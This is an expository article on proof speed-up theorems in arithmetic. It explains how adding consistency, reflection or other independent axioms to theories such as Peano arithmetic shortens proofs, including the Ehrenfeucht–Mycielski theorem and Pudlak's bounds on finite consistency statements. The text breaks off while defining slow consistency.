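# How adding consistency or reflection axioms shortens proofs

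## What does it mean for one theory to shorten another's proofs?

Speed-up theorems in mathematical logic compare two formal theories that prove the same statement, and show that its shortest proof can be enormously longer in one theory than in the other. Usually the theory with the shorter proof is formed by adding an axiom to the other, often one stating that the other is free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel announced the first such theorem in 1936 but, as Buss notes in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (2021), never supplied a proof. The theorems distinguish what follows from a set of axioms in principle from what a person or a machine could actually derive. They also raise the practical question of whether an idealised agent that acts only on what it can prove, and has limited time to search, should adopt stronger axioms.

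### Theories, proofs and their length

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. The rules here are those of first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some". There may be infinitely many axioms, provided that an algorithm can list them. The standard theory of the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, successor (the operation that takes each number to the next), addition and multiplication. A few axioms, such as x + 0 = x, specify how these behave. The others come from the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with that property also has it, then every number has it. PA has one such axiom for every property its language can express, so it has infinitely many, but they can be recognised mechanically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness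 Theorems* points out. Removing induction leaves roughly Robinson arithmetic, or Q, a much weaker theory.

A proof in a theory T is a finite string of symbols listing formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. In *The Lengths of Proofs*, a handbook chapter on the subject, Pudlak (1998) requires any notion of proof to allow a machine to check proofs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the string's length. "T proves φ" means that such a string ending in φ exists, even if nobody has written it down.

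The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and ‖φ‖_T is the length of the shortest T-proof of φ. (Some authors count lines instead, which changes several of the theorems.) Counting symbols only makes sense with a compact notation for numbers. Textbooks often write three as SSS0, with one S for each application of successor, so a million takes a million and one symbols. Any proof of a sentence that mentions n would then have at least n symbols, and the numerals would dominate every comparison. Pudlak therefore uses binary, writing the number with binary digits a₀, a₁, a₂, starting from the units, as the term a₀ + 2·(a₁ + 2·a₂), and so on. A million has twenty binary digits, so its numeral has a few hundred symbols at most. In general, the numeral for n has on the order of log n symbols.

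The choice of logical rules matters much less. Enayat, Łełyk and Wcisło observe in *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019) that any two standard proof systems simulate each other with at most a polynomial increase in length, so a theorem about exponential growth still holds when the proof system changes. But even when two lists of axioms have the same theorems, a theorem's shortest proof can be much longer from one list than from the other, so a theory here always comes with a fixed list of axioms.

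### True, or merely free of contradiction

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. For theories of arithmetic, this is equivalent to not proving 0 = 1, since anything follows from a contradiction. A theory of arithmetic is sound if all its theorems are true of the natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, because a sentence and its negation are never both true.

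A consistent theory can be false of the natural numbers, and Robinson arithmetic (Q) gives an example. *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems* (Heck 2022) shows that Q does not prove that every number differs from its successor. The argument adds one extra object, Augustus Caesar, to the natural numbers. Caesar's successor is Caesar. Caesar plus anything is Caesar, and Caesar times anything is Caesar, except that Caesar times 0 is 0. All the axioms of Q hold in this enlarged system. Adding the axiom "some number is its own successor" to Q therefore gives a consistent theory, since all its axioms hold in the system with Caesar and no contradiction holds in any system. But the new axiom is false of the natural numbers.

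Calculations with particular numbers cannot show that the new axiom is false. For each n, the new theory proves that n differs from n + 1, just as Q does, and the false axiom is only that an exception exists. So a theory can prove every instance of a general law without proving the law itself. PA proves this law by induction, so adding the axiom to PA produces a contradiction.

### Arithmetic about proofs

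Theories of numbers can express facts about proofs because a string of symbols can be coded as a number, just as a computer stores a text file as a binary number. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is an arithmetical formula that holds of two numbers exactly when the first codes a T-proof of the formula that the second codes. The provability predicate, Pr(φ), is the arithmetical sentence that some number codes a T-proof of φ. Con(T) is the negation of Pr(0 = 1), the sentence that T has no proof of 0 = 1. The finite consistency statement Con(T, n) is the weaker sentence that no T-proof with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction.

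Con(T, n) concerns only finitely many strings. If T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T can prove it by brute force, checking every string of up to n symbols and verifying that none is a proof of 0 = 1. With an alphabet of twenty symbols and n = 100, there are more than 10¹³⁰ strings, so this proof is too long to write out, though T may have a shorter one. Con(T) covers every n at once. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic proves its own consistency statement. So T again proves each instance but not the general statement.

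The theorem depends on writing Pr in the ordinary way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant, due to J. Barkley Rosser, in which a proof doesn't count if a proof of the negation has a smaller code number. If the theory is consistent, this variant picks out the same theorems as Pr, but the "consistency statement" built from it is provable.

Consistency, as the example with Caesar shows, is a weak guarantee. A stronger axiom would be "whatever T proves is true", but by a theorem of Alfred Tarski the language of arithmetic has no formula that defines truth for its own sentences. Logicians get round this with a scheme, the reflection axioms, which has a separate instance for each sentence φ:

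Pr(φ) → φ

Löb's theorem identifies the instances that T already has: T proves Pr(φ) → φ only when T proves φ itself.

The instance of reflection for 0 = 1 amounts to Con(T), because T refutes 0 = 1. According to *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), Con(T) is also equivalent to reflection for all purely universal sentences, those of the form "every number passes this mechanical test". If T proved a false sentence of this form, some number would fail the test, T could confirm the failure by calculation, and T would be inconsistent. Cordón-Franco, Fernández-Duque and colleagues prove a general version of this argument in *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2015).

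The argument fails for Σ₁ sentences, which have the form "some number passes this test". For example, Q with Caesar's axiom is consistent but proves a false Σ₁ sentence. Reflection for Σ₁ sentences therefore assumes more than consistency, and reflection for all sentences, called local reflection, assumes still more. Local reflection proves that T + Con(T) is consistent. If T refuted Con(T), reflection would imply that Con(T) is false, but reflection also proves Con(T). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T + Con(T) cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

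At the top stands uniform reflection, which applies to formulas with a variable:

for every x, Pr(φ(x)) → φ(x)

A single uniform reflection axiom covers infinitely many sentences at once, and *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* notes that the uniform scheme is strictly stronger than the local one. Cordón-Franco and colleagues cite a 1968 result by Georg Kreisel and Azriel Levy that shows how strong it is. Primitive recursive arithmetic is much weaker than PA, and many regard it as capturing finitist mathematics, but adding uniform reflection for it yields exactly PA.

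If T is sound, then T + Con(T) proves more theorems than T, T with local reflection proves more still, and T with uniform reflection proves more than that.

The reflection rule lets us conclude φ once T has proved Pr(φ). The rule needs a finished proof of Pr(φ), whereas the axiom Pr(φ) → φ can be used in the middle of an argument, under any hypothesis. For sentences, the rule adds no theorems to a theory whose Σ₁ theorems are all true, as Pona and Joosten note in *The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019). Pr(φ) is itself a Σ₁ sentence, so if T proves it, it is true, and T already has a proof of φ. The rule could therefore only shorten proofs here. But if φ has a free variable x and the rule leads from "for every x, Pr(φ(x))" to "for every x, φ(x)", it becomes as strong as uniform reflection.

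### Speed-up

Let S be a second theory, typically T with more axioms. Every T-proof is then also an S-proof, so the shortest proof of a sentence in S is never longer than the shortest one in T. S has speed-up f over T if infinitely many theorems φ of T satisfy

‖φ‖ in T > f(‖φ‖ in S).

For example, if f(m) is 2ᵐ and one of these theorems has an S-proof of 100 symbols, then every T-proof of it has more than 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, about 10³⁰. The definition covers only theorems of T; proving sentences that T cannot prove is a separate advantage of S.

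The words "infinitely many" exclude trivial cases. If T already proves the new axiom in a million symbols, any proof that uses the axiom can be turned into a proof in T by adding those symbols at the start, so the axiom never saves much more than a million symbols. In interesting cases, the saving grows with the length of the proofs. Some papers make this growth explicit with a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, .... For superexponential speed-up, *Axiomatizing provable n-provability* (2018) requires that φₙ have a proof of size polynomial in n in one theory, while every proof of φₙ in the other is at least as long as a fixed power of a tower of n twos.

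Proving a speed-up over T requires a lower bound, an argument that no short T-proof exists. This is hard because the argument must cover all T-proofs, including the ones nobody has thought of. For example, Robinson arithmetic (Q) does not prove that addition is commutative, though it proves n + m = m + n for any two given numbers. The obvious proof unrolls the addition one successor at a time, in about m steps. With commutativity as an axiom, a single substitution gives a proof of roughly log n + log m symbols. This is exponentially shorter than the obvious proof, but Pudlak shows that Q has other proofs of these sentences whose length is only polynomial in the number of digits, so the axiom does not give an exponential speed-up on them.

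The results differ mainly in how fast f grows. The table gives an example of each relevant growth rate, with its values at small inputs.

| Rate of growth | Example | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n² | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Exponential | 2ⁿ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Tower of exponentials | n twos, each the exponent of the one below | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 2^65,536 |
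| Provably total in PA | a tower whose height is the previous value | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos | a tower whose height is that number |
| Computable, not provably total in PA | number of terms in the Goodstein sequence from n | 2 | 4 | 6 | more than 10^121,000,000 | far larger again |

Logicians usually disregard polynomial differences in proof length, since changing the proof system can produce them. The number 2^65,536 has 19,729 decimal digits. The function in the third row is non-elementary because it outgrows every exponential tower of fixed height.

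The last two rows depend on a theory. A computable function is provably total in T if T proves that it gives an output for every input. PA proves that the function in the fourth row is total, and it proves the same for functions that grow much faster. The Goodstein sequences of the fifth row are sequences of whole numbers that may climb for a very long time before they fall to 0. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this. A computer program can therefore count the terms of any Goodstein sequence, but PA does not prove that the count always finishes. The strongest kind of claim is that S has speed-up f over T for every computable f.

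### Theorems without usable proofs

If T is a consistent theory that contains Q, no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest T-proof. Suppose a computable function b did, so that every theorem with k symbols had a proof of at most b(k) symbols. An algorithm could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by computing the bound and checking every string up to that length. But T is undecidable, which means that no such algorithm exists, so b cannot exist either. For example, some theorem of k symbols has no proof shorter than a tower of k twos.

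Some philosophers and logicians doubt that such lengths are numbers in any concrete sense. Buss, in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, gives 67^(257^729) as an example. He also describes how Rohit Parikh, in 1971, treated even exponentiation as infeasible and proposed a weaker arithmetic without it. Even someone who accepts all of these numbers can't use a proof of 2^65,536 symbols, because nobody will ever write it down and check it.

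## Does every new independent axiom shorten some proofs?

A sentence α is independent of a theory T if T neither proves nor refutes it. If T contains Robinson arithmetic (Q), then adding any independent sentence as an axiom gives speed-up over T by every computable function. This follows from a theorem in a two-page paper, *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* by Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971):

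If T + ¬α is undecidable, then for every computable function f, some theorem of T has a shortest proof in T longer than f(n), where n is the length of its shortest proof in T + α.

The condition is about T + ¬α, the theory with the opposite axiom, for a reason that the proof makes clear.

By the theorem, every computable f fails as a bound at least once, and it follows that each f fails for infinitely many theorems. If f failed for only finitely many, we could choose a T-proof of each, add the length of the longest one to f, and get a computable bound with no exceptions. So T + α has speed-up f over T for every computable f.

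### The proof

Suppose some computable f were a bound. We can assume that f never decreases, since otherwise we can replace f(m) with the largest of f(0), ..., f(m). The following algorithm would then decide whether T + ¬α proves a given sentence φ.

1. Form the sentence "α or φ". T proves it exactly when T + ¬α proves φ, because "α or φ" is logically equivalent to "if not α, then φ".
2. Write down this proof of "α or φ" in T + α:
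   - α (the new axiom)
   - α → (α or φ) (an axiom of logic)
   - α or φ (from the two lines above)
3. If α has a symbols and φ has b, this proof has about 4a + 2b symbols. Apply f to its exact length and call the result N. If T proves "α or φ" at all, it has a proof with at most N symbols.
4. Check every string of up to N symbols. If one of them is a T-proof of "α or φ", then T + ¬α proves φ. If none is, it doesn't.

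But T + ¬α is undecidable, so this algorithm cannot exist, and neither can f.

Pudlak gives the argument in a few lines and draws a broad corollary from it. Suppose that T contains Q, and that S adds axioms to T and proves at least one theorem that T does not. Then some axiom α of S is not a theorem of T, so T + ¬α is consistent. T + ¬α also contains Q, and every consistent theory that contains Q is undecidable, so the theorem applies to T + α. Every proof in T + α is also a proof in S, so S has speed-up over T by every computable function, however weak the new axiom is.

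In 1936 Gödel announced a result about a sequence of theories that starts with PA, then adds sets of numbers to give second-order arithmetic, then sets of those sets, and so on. He stated that each theory has speed-up over the previous one by every computable function, counting steps. Buss credits Andrzej Mostowski, in 1952, and then Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski with proving this for length in symbols. Statman and Buss supplied the different arguments needed for counting steps. The 1971 theorem shows that speed-up doesn't require new kinds of object, since adding a single unprovable sentence about numbers is enough.

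### An example with the consistency of PA

Let T be PA and let α be Con(PA). The opposite theory, PA + ¬Con(PA), is consistent because PA does not prove Con(PA). Now compare two disjunctions:

- "PA is consistent, or PA proves 2 + 2 = 5."
- "PA is consistent, or 2 + 2 = 5."

PA proves "PA is consistent or PA proves 2 + 2 = 5", because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, and PA can carry out this reasoning. But PA does not prove "PA is consistent or 2 + 2 = 5". PA refutes 2 + 2 = 5, so a proof of this disjunction would yield a proof that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

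In PA + Con(PA), both sentences have the same three-line proof, which doesn't use the second half. If Con(PA) took 1,000 symbols to write and the second half took 500, the proof would have about 5,000 symbols. If 2ᵐ were a valid bound, then either sentence, if provable in PA, would have a PA-proof of at most about 2^5,000 symbols, and a search up to that length would show which sentence PA proves. These two cases are easy to settle without a search, but by the theorem, no computable bound would make such a search reliable for every φ.

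The example also shows why proofs get shorter. Apart from a few lines of logic, a T-proof of "α or φ" is a derivation of φ from ¬α. In T + α, this derivation is unnecessary because "α or φ" follows immediately from α. Since T + ¬α is undecidable, some of these derivations are enormous compared with φ, and in those cases "α or φ" needs a very long proof in T.

### Which theorems get shorter proofs?

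If T contains Q, then for each computable f we can use a self-referential sentence to construct a specific theorem that gets a shorter proof, something the argument by contradiction doesn't give us. Let φ be the sentence "no T-proof of 'α or φ' has at most N symbols", where N is again f of the length of the three-line proof. Suppose T had such a short proof of "α or φ". Then φ would be false, and T could prove this by calculation. Combined with "α or φ", this would give a T-proof of α, but T does not prove α. So there is no such short proof, and φ is true. T can prove φ by checking all strings of up to N symbols, so it also proves "α or φ", but only with more than N symbols.

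Even in an explicit example, the sentence whose proof gets shorter is artificial. Anyone who accepts α must accept "α or φ", whatever φ is, and learns nothing about φ from it. The theorem does not show whether α shortens the proof of any sentence that mathematicians already wanted to prove.

A theory T that is slightly stronger than S has much shorter proofs of some theorems they share, but this doesn't settle how long S's proofs of a particular family of sentences must be. For example, *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) shows that for some stronger theories T, S proves each of T's finite consistency statements, Con(T, n), with a proof whose length is polynomial in n.

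*Two recursion theoretic characterizations of proof speed-ups* (1989) gives an exact condition for speed-up on a chosen set A of T's theorems. S has speed-up over T on A by every computable function exactly when no algorithm can list a set that contains every sentence provable in S but not in T and contains no member of A.

If A is a set of theorems of T and an algorithm can tell which sentences belong to it, then some computable function of a member's length bounds the length of its shortest T-proof. For each length m, the algorithm lists the members of A with at most m symbols, searches for a T-proof of each, and reports the length of the longest proof it finds. Every search ends, because every member of A is a theorem. So no such set can show speed-up by every computable function at once. This limit doesn't apply to the self-referential sentences only because each function f requires a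 new sentence.

### When the saving is limited

For theories that do not contain Q, an independent axiom may shorten proofs very little. One example is adding the axiom "there are at least two objects" to pure first-order logic in the language of arithmetic, with no axioms about zero, successor, addition or multiplication. The original theory is undecidable, and the new axiom is independent of it because logic alone allows a world with a single object.

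In the opposite theory, there is exactly one object, so every equation is true and quantifiers make no difference. A short calculation therefore settles any sentence. A proof of φ from the stronger theory can be turned into a proof in pure logic by splitting into two cases. The original proof covers the case of at least two objects, and the calculation covers the case of one. The combined proof is only polynomially longer than the original, so the axiom gives at most a polynomial speed-up.

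Adding a different axiom to pure logic gives a speed-up that exceeds every computable function. The axiom states that at least one axiom of Q is false, which a single sentence can express because Q has finitely many axioms. The speed-up is this large because adding the sentence's negation instead gives Q, which is undecidable.

Undecidability of T + ¬α is necessary as well as sufficient. If T + ¬α is decidable, an algorithm can list all proofs in T + α with up to m symbols and pick out the conclusions that T + ¬α also proves, which are exactly the ones that T proves. It can then find a T-proof of each, and the length of the longest is a computable bound on the speed-up. *Some results on measure independent Gödel speed-ups* (Solomon, 1978) gives a more general condition that applies to any two theories and does not depend on a particular measure of proof length. S has speed-up over T by every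 computable function exactly when no algorithm can list the sentences that S proves and T leaves undecided. The paper also shows that a theory has a consistent extension with this much speed-up exactly when the theory is undecidable.

Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication, proves or refutes every sentence in its language, so there is no independent axiom to add. But proof lengths still depend on which axioms are used. Pakhomov and Daoud (2026) compare two lists of axioms in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*. Both lists start with the same few basic axioms. The first adds induction for every property the language can express. The second adds, for each prime p, the axiom that every number leaves one of the remainders 0, ..., p − 1 when divided by p.

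The sentences they compare state that every number can be divided, with a remainder, by every number up to 2^(2ⁿ). The language has no multiplication sign, but one can define multiplication by small numbers in it, then use each definition to build another whose range is the square of the previous one. A method due to Robert Solovay keeps the length of these formulas polynomial in n.

With induction, the length of the proof is also polynomial in n. The induction step from x to x + 1 adds one to the remainder or, if the remainder is already as large as possible, sets it to zero and adds one to the quotient. Pakhomov and Daoud show that any proof from the second list must use the axiom for some prime larger than 2^(2ⁿ − 1), by constructing systems of objects in which the axioms for all smaller primes hold but the sentence fails. The axiom for p contains a sum of p copies of the same variable,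 so for n = 5 the proof must include an axiom with more than two billion symbols. Induction thus gives at least a double-exponential speed-up. Pakhomov and Daoud also prove that triple-exponential length is always enough for proofs from the second list, which limits the speed-up.

### False axioms shorten proofs too

The theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski does not require α to be true. Let α be ¬Con(PA), the false statement that PA is inconsistent. Then PA + ¬α is equivalent to PA + Con(PA), which is undecidable because it is consistent and contains Q. PA + ¬Con(PA) therefore has speed-up over PA by every computable function, although it is false and proves its own inconsistency.

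More generally, if T contains Q and α is independent of T, then T + α and T + ¬α both have this speed-up over T. Shortening some proofs enormously is therefore no reason to prefer an axiom to its negation.

For example, number all programs and let F(n) be the sentence "PA is inconsistent, or program n eventually halts". If program n halts, PA can prove F(n) by verifying the run step by step. If it never halts, F(n) is false, so PA, which is sound, does not prove it.

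With ¬Con(PA) as an axiom, F(n) has a three-line proof for every n, with on the order of log n symbols. Suppose we could compute, from the length of this short proof, a bound on the length of the shortest PA-proof of F(n) whenever one exists. Then we could find out whether program n halts by searching for a PA-proof of F(n) up to that bound. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so no such computable bound exists. For some programs that halt, the false axiom therefore replaces a very long PA-proof with three lines. Those three lines establish nothing about the program, because they also prove F(n) for programs that run forever.

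Di Paola's *A theorem on shortening the length of proof in formal systems of arithmetic* (1975) concerns a set of numbers that an algorithm can list, such as the numbers of the halting programs. A formula F represents the set, meaning that T proves F(n) exactly when n is in the set. The paper compares the lengths of proofs of F(n) in T and in T plus any sentence that T leaves undecided. Solomon later generalised the result.

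All the theorems whose proofs ¬Con(PA) shortens are true, since PA also proves them. But they are hard to recognise among the theorems of PA + ¬Con(PA), some of which are false. Carl (2014), in *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms*, proves that if T + ¬α is undecidable, no algorithm can take an arbitrary proof in T + α and determine whether T alone proves its conclusion.

Carl uses the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski to show that no algorithm can decide which theorems of T + α are already provable in T. Such an algorithm would pick out the theorems of T just as a decision procedure for T + ¬α would, and so give a computable bound on how much α shortens proofs. The theorem rules out any such bound. The same argument applies to axioms that mathematicians use. For example, no algorithm can tell which theorems of standard set theory can be proved without the axiom of choice,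 or how much induction a theorem of PA requires.

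## How much does a consistency statement shorten proofs, and of which sentences?

The sentence "this sentence has no PA-proof shorter than a googolplex symbols" is true, and PA can prove it, but only with a proof of at least a googolplex (10^(10¹⁰⁰)) symbols, too many for anyone to ever write out. PA + Con(PA) has a short proof of the same sentence.

Gödel's method of self-reference turns the sentence into one of arithmetic. It gives a sentence G for which PA proves:

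G ↔ no PA-proof of G has fewer than a googolplex symbols

A binary numeral for a googolplex would have more than 10¹⁰⁰ digits, so G contains a short formula that defines the number instead.

Suppose PA had a proof of G with fewer than a googolplex symbols. A line-by-line check of that proof, carried out in PA, would prove that it exists, which would refute G. PA would then prove both G and its negation. Since PA is consistent, there is no such proof, and so G is true.

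PA can also prove G by checking every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols, of which there are about 20^googolplex if the alphabet has twenty symbols. There may be shorter PA-proofs, but because G is true, none has fewer than a googolplex symbols.

In PA + Con(PA), the argument for the truth of G becomes a formal proof:

1. Suppose some PA-proof of G has fewer than a googolplex symbols.
2. Then PA proves that this proof exists, since PA can check any given proof.
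3. By the equivalence above, PA therefore proves the negation of G.
4. PA now proves both G and its negation, which contradicts Con(PA).
5. So there is no such proof, and G follows.

This proof refers to a supposed PA-proof of G without writing it out. Step 2 uses a general fact that PA proves once, by induction: whenever a string is a PA-proof of a sentence, PA proves that it is. If we replace the googolplex with any other number N that has a short description, PA needs at least N symbols to prove the resulting sentence, while PA + Con(PA) needs a fixed number plus a few more to describe N. According to *proving peano arithmetic partially consistent* (2017), Gödel's 1936 paper on proof length implicitly relied on sentences of this kind.

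### A lower bound for finite consistency

The short proof of G uses only part of Con(PA). If PA had a proof of G shorter than a googolplex, it would also have a proof of a contradiction that was not very much longer. It is therefore enough to assume that PA has no contradictions up to a certain length, which is a finite consistency statement. Harvey Friedman used this connection in an unpublished manuscript of 1979 to show that finite consistency statements themselves need long proofs, and Pudlak published a proof in 1986:

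If T is consistent, contains Q, and has axioms that a machine can recognise in polynomial time, then for some ε > 0, every T-proof of Con(T, n) has at least n^ε symbols.

The argument depends on how many symbols T needs to verify one of its own proofs. If T proves a sentence in n symbols, T can also prove that such a proof exists, by writing the proof as a number and checking each line. Let h(n) be the maximum number of symbols this takes. With an efficient coding, h(n) is at most a fixed power of n.

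Now let D(n) be the sentence "no T-proof of D(n) has at most n symbols". The argument has three steps.

1. If T proved D(n) in n symbols, T would also prove in about h(n) symbols that such a proof exists, and so refute D(n). Joining the two proofs would give a contradiction of roughly h(n) symbols, ignoring constant factors. T is consistent, so every proof of D(n) has more than n symbols.
2. T can carry out step 1 itself, for all n at once. It proves "for every x, if T has no contradiction of about h(x) symbols, then D(x)". Applying this to a particular n adds only a power of log n symbols.
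3. A T-proof of Con(T, h(n)) therefore gives a T-proof of D(n) that is barely longer. Since D(n) needs more than n symbols, Con(T, h(n)) needs nearly n symbols as well.

If h(n) were n², for example, then Con(T, n²) would need about n symbols, so Con(T, n) would need about √n. For n = 10¹², this is about a million symbols.

Friedman's 1979 argument gave an exponent of 1/4 because it applied the squaring estimate twice. Friedman (2017), in *774*, a post to a foundations of mathematics mailing list, applies it once and obtains 1/2. He also suggests that checking requires much less than n², perhaps n times a logarithmic factor, which would bring the bound close to n. Pudlak had already proved a bound of n/(log n)², up to a constant factor, for proofs with an extra rule that introduces a name for an object once its existence has been proved. These bounds hold for large n and do not specify the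 constants. Friedman calls the situation for actual numbers, in formal systems close to mathematical practice, rather unclear.

*Incompleteness in the finite domain* points out that the n^ε lower bound implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T proved Con(T), substituting the numeral for n would give a T-proof of Con(T, n) with length on the order of log n symbols, which is less than n^ε for large n.

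### An upper bound from partial definitions of truth

Proving Con(T, n) by checking every string of n symbols takes exponentially many steps. Friedman asked whether T has proofs of Con(T, n) whose length is polynomial in n. Pudlak showed that many theories have such proofs, including PA and the standard set theory ZF.

The natural way to show that T is consistent is to prove that its axioms are true, that its rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. By Tarski's theorem, T cannot define truth for all its sentences, so it cannot express this argument in full. But the formulas in a proof with n symbols have connectives and quantifiers nested at most n deep, and T has a formula that defines truth up to that depth.

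We build this formula in stages, defining truth at each depth from truth at the depth below. For example, "A and B" is true if A is true and B is true, and "for every x, A(x)" is true if A(x) is true of every object. In a naive version, each stage would contain several copies of the previous one, so the length would grow exponentially. An equivalent formula uses the previous stage only once, which keeps the length polynomial in n.

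With this truth definition, T proves that each of its axioms up to depth n is true and that the rules preserve truth. Let P(x) be the statement that every formula with a proof of at most x symbols, and depth at most n, is true. T proves P(0) and that P(x) implies P(x + 1), then derives P(1), P(2) and so on up to P(n). Since 0 = 1 is not true, P(n) implies that no proof of at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1. This argument takes about n steps, each of polynomial length, so the whole proof has polynomial length.

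Each n requires its own truth definition, so these proofs never combine into a proof of Con(T). But *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes that an algorithm can construct them in polynomial time. They shorten the PA-proof of the googolplex sentence G from about 20^googolplex symbols to some fixed power of a googolplex.

For theories with finitely many axioms and the extra rule for naming objects, Pudlak improved the upper bound to a constant times n. Ignoring the unknown constants, the upper and lower bounds then differ only by a factor of (log n)². For n = 1,000,000, the lower bound n/(log n)² is about 2,500, so the shortest proof would have between 2,500 and a million symbols.

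The upper bound requires T to have finitely many axioms, or infinitely many that follow suitable patterns, such as the induction axioms of PA. An irregular list of axioms may not have such short proofs. Suppose S has no polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements of some stronger theory T, as Pudlak conjectures for every S and a suitable T. For each number N, we can add to S the axiom that N does not code a T-proof of a contradiction. S already proves each of these axioms by calculation, so its theorems stay the same. But *Incompleteness in the finite domain* shows that the new list has no polynomial-length proofs of its own finite consistency statements, because such proofs would yield short proofs in S of T's finite consistency statements.

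In the mailing-list post *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, Timothy Chow remarks that the upper bound may be of limited philosophical interest, since anyone who finds proofs in T convincing presumably already accepts Con(T). But the bound also limits how much Con(T) can shorten proofs of the sentences Con(T, n). T + Con(T) proves Con(T, n) in on the order of log n symbols, while the shortest proof in T has at least n^ε symbols and at most a fixed power of n, so the saving is exponential but no greater.

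### Pudlak's speed-up theorem

We can get a larger saving by replacing n with a much larger number that has a short description. Let f be an increasing computable function, such as the one that takes n to a tower of n twos, and let Con(T, f(n)) stand for the sentence "there is a number y equal to f(n), and no T-proof with at most y symbols ends in a contradiction". This sentence contains a numeral for n and a formula defining f, so it is short even when f(n) is enormous.

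The function f must be provably total in T, and whenever f(n) = m, T must have a proof of this equation whose length is polynomial in the number of digits of n and m. The tower function meets the second condition because we can quickly check whether m is a tower of n twos by taking logarithms repeatedly.

The second condition excludes very little. If a machine computes f(n) in t steps, we can replace f(n) with 2ᵗ, which is at least as large, up to minor details of coding, and has about t binary digits. A proof of length polynomial in t is long enough to write out the whole computation, so the new function satisfies the condition.

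Pudlak proves that for sufficiently strong T and every such f, there is a δ > 0 such that, for large n:

- the shortest proof of Con(T, f(n)) in T has at least f(n)^δ symbols;
- the shortest proof in T + Con(T) has on the order of log n symbols.

The short proof combines "for every x, f(x) exists", which T proves because f is provably total, with "for every x, T has no contradiction with at most x symbols", which is Con(T). Substituting the numeral for n into the first statement and the value of f(n) into the second gives Con(T, f(n)). The proof does not need to contain the numeral for f(n).

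For the lower bound, let m = f(n) and suppose T proves Con(T, f(n)) in L symbols. T also proves f(n) = m in at most a power of log m symbols. Together these give a T-proof of Con(T, m), which must have at least m^ε symbols. So L is at least m^ε minus a power of log m, which exceeds m^δ for any δ < ε when m is large enough.

For any provably total function g, we can choose an f that grows sufficiently faster than g, so T + Con(T) has speed-up over T by every function provably total in T. Pudlak's theorem also gives a similarly short proof, in T itself, that T proves Con(T, f(n)).

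As an example, let T be PA, let f be the tower function and let n = 5. Then f(5) is 2^65,536. If δ were 1/10, the bound for PA would be

(2^65,536)^(1/10) = 2^6,553.6, or about 10^1,973 symbols.

In PA + Con(PA), the proof consists of a part that is the same for every n and a few copies of the numeral for 5, which is 101 in binary. If n is 6, the bound for PA becomes 2 to the power of 2^65,536/10. The proof in PA + Con(PA) doesn't get longer, because 6 is 110 in binary and its numeral has the same number of symbols.

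The value 1/10 is only an illustration, since the theorem does not specify δ. The bound is also asymptotic, so it is guaranteed only for sufficiently large n, and 5 may not be large enough. For n = 4, the same formula gives 65,536^(1/10), or about three symbols, which is uninformative.

### A smaller gap, but on explicit sentences

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved that adding any unprovable axiom to PA gives speed-up by every computable function. Pudlak's theorem guarantees speed-up only by functions that are provably total in T, and only for extensions of T that prove Con(T), but it identifies the sentences whose proofs get shorter.

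Each sentence Con(T, f(n)) states only that a finite search finds nothing. A function f is primitive recursive, as the tower function is, if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. For any such f, a program of the same kind can carry out the search for every n. So Con(T) gives speed-up by every primitive recursive function, even among sentences that such a program could settle.

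For a fixed f, an algorithm can recognise the sentences Con(T, f(n)), so these sentences cannot give speed-up by every computable function at once. A larger speed-up requires a new f.

Adding ¬Con(PA) to PA also gives speed-up by every computable function, but unlike Con(PA), it shortens proofs of finite consistency statements at most polynomially. If PA + ¬Con(PA) had a contradiction of n symbols, PA would have a proof of Con(PA) of similar length. The argument for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem would turn that proof into a contradiction in PA of length at most nᵏ for some k, ignoring constants.

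PA can prove all this for every n. So if PA + ¬Con(PA) had a very short proof of Con(PA, nᵏ), it would also have a very short proof of its own finite consistency up to n. The lower bound, applied to PA + ¬Con(PA), rules this out. That theory needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0, to prove Con(PA, n), whereas PA + Con(PA) needs only about log n.

### Slow consistency

Some true axioms that resemble Con(PA) also do little to shorten proofs of these sentences. The main example is slow consistency, which Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann introduced in 2013.

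PA is the union of a series of weaker theories IΣ₁, IΣ₂, IΣ₃, ..., where IΣₓ has induction only for formulas that begin with at most x alternating blocks of "some" and "every". Any proof in PA uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in one of these theories. Con(PA) therefore amounts to "for every x, IΣₓ is consistent". The slow consistency statement, Con*(PA), adds a condition:

for every x, if F(x) exists, then IΣₓ is consistent.

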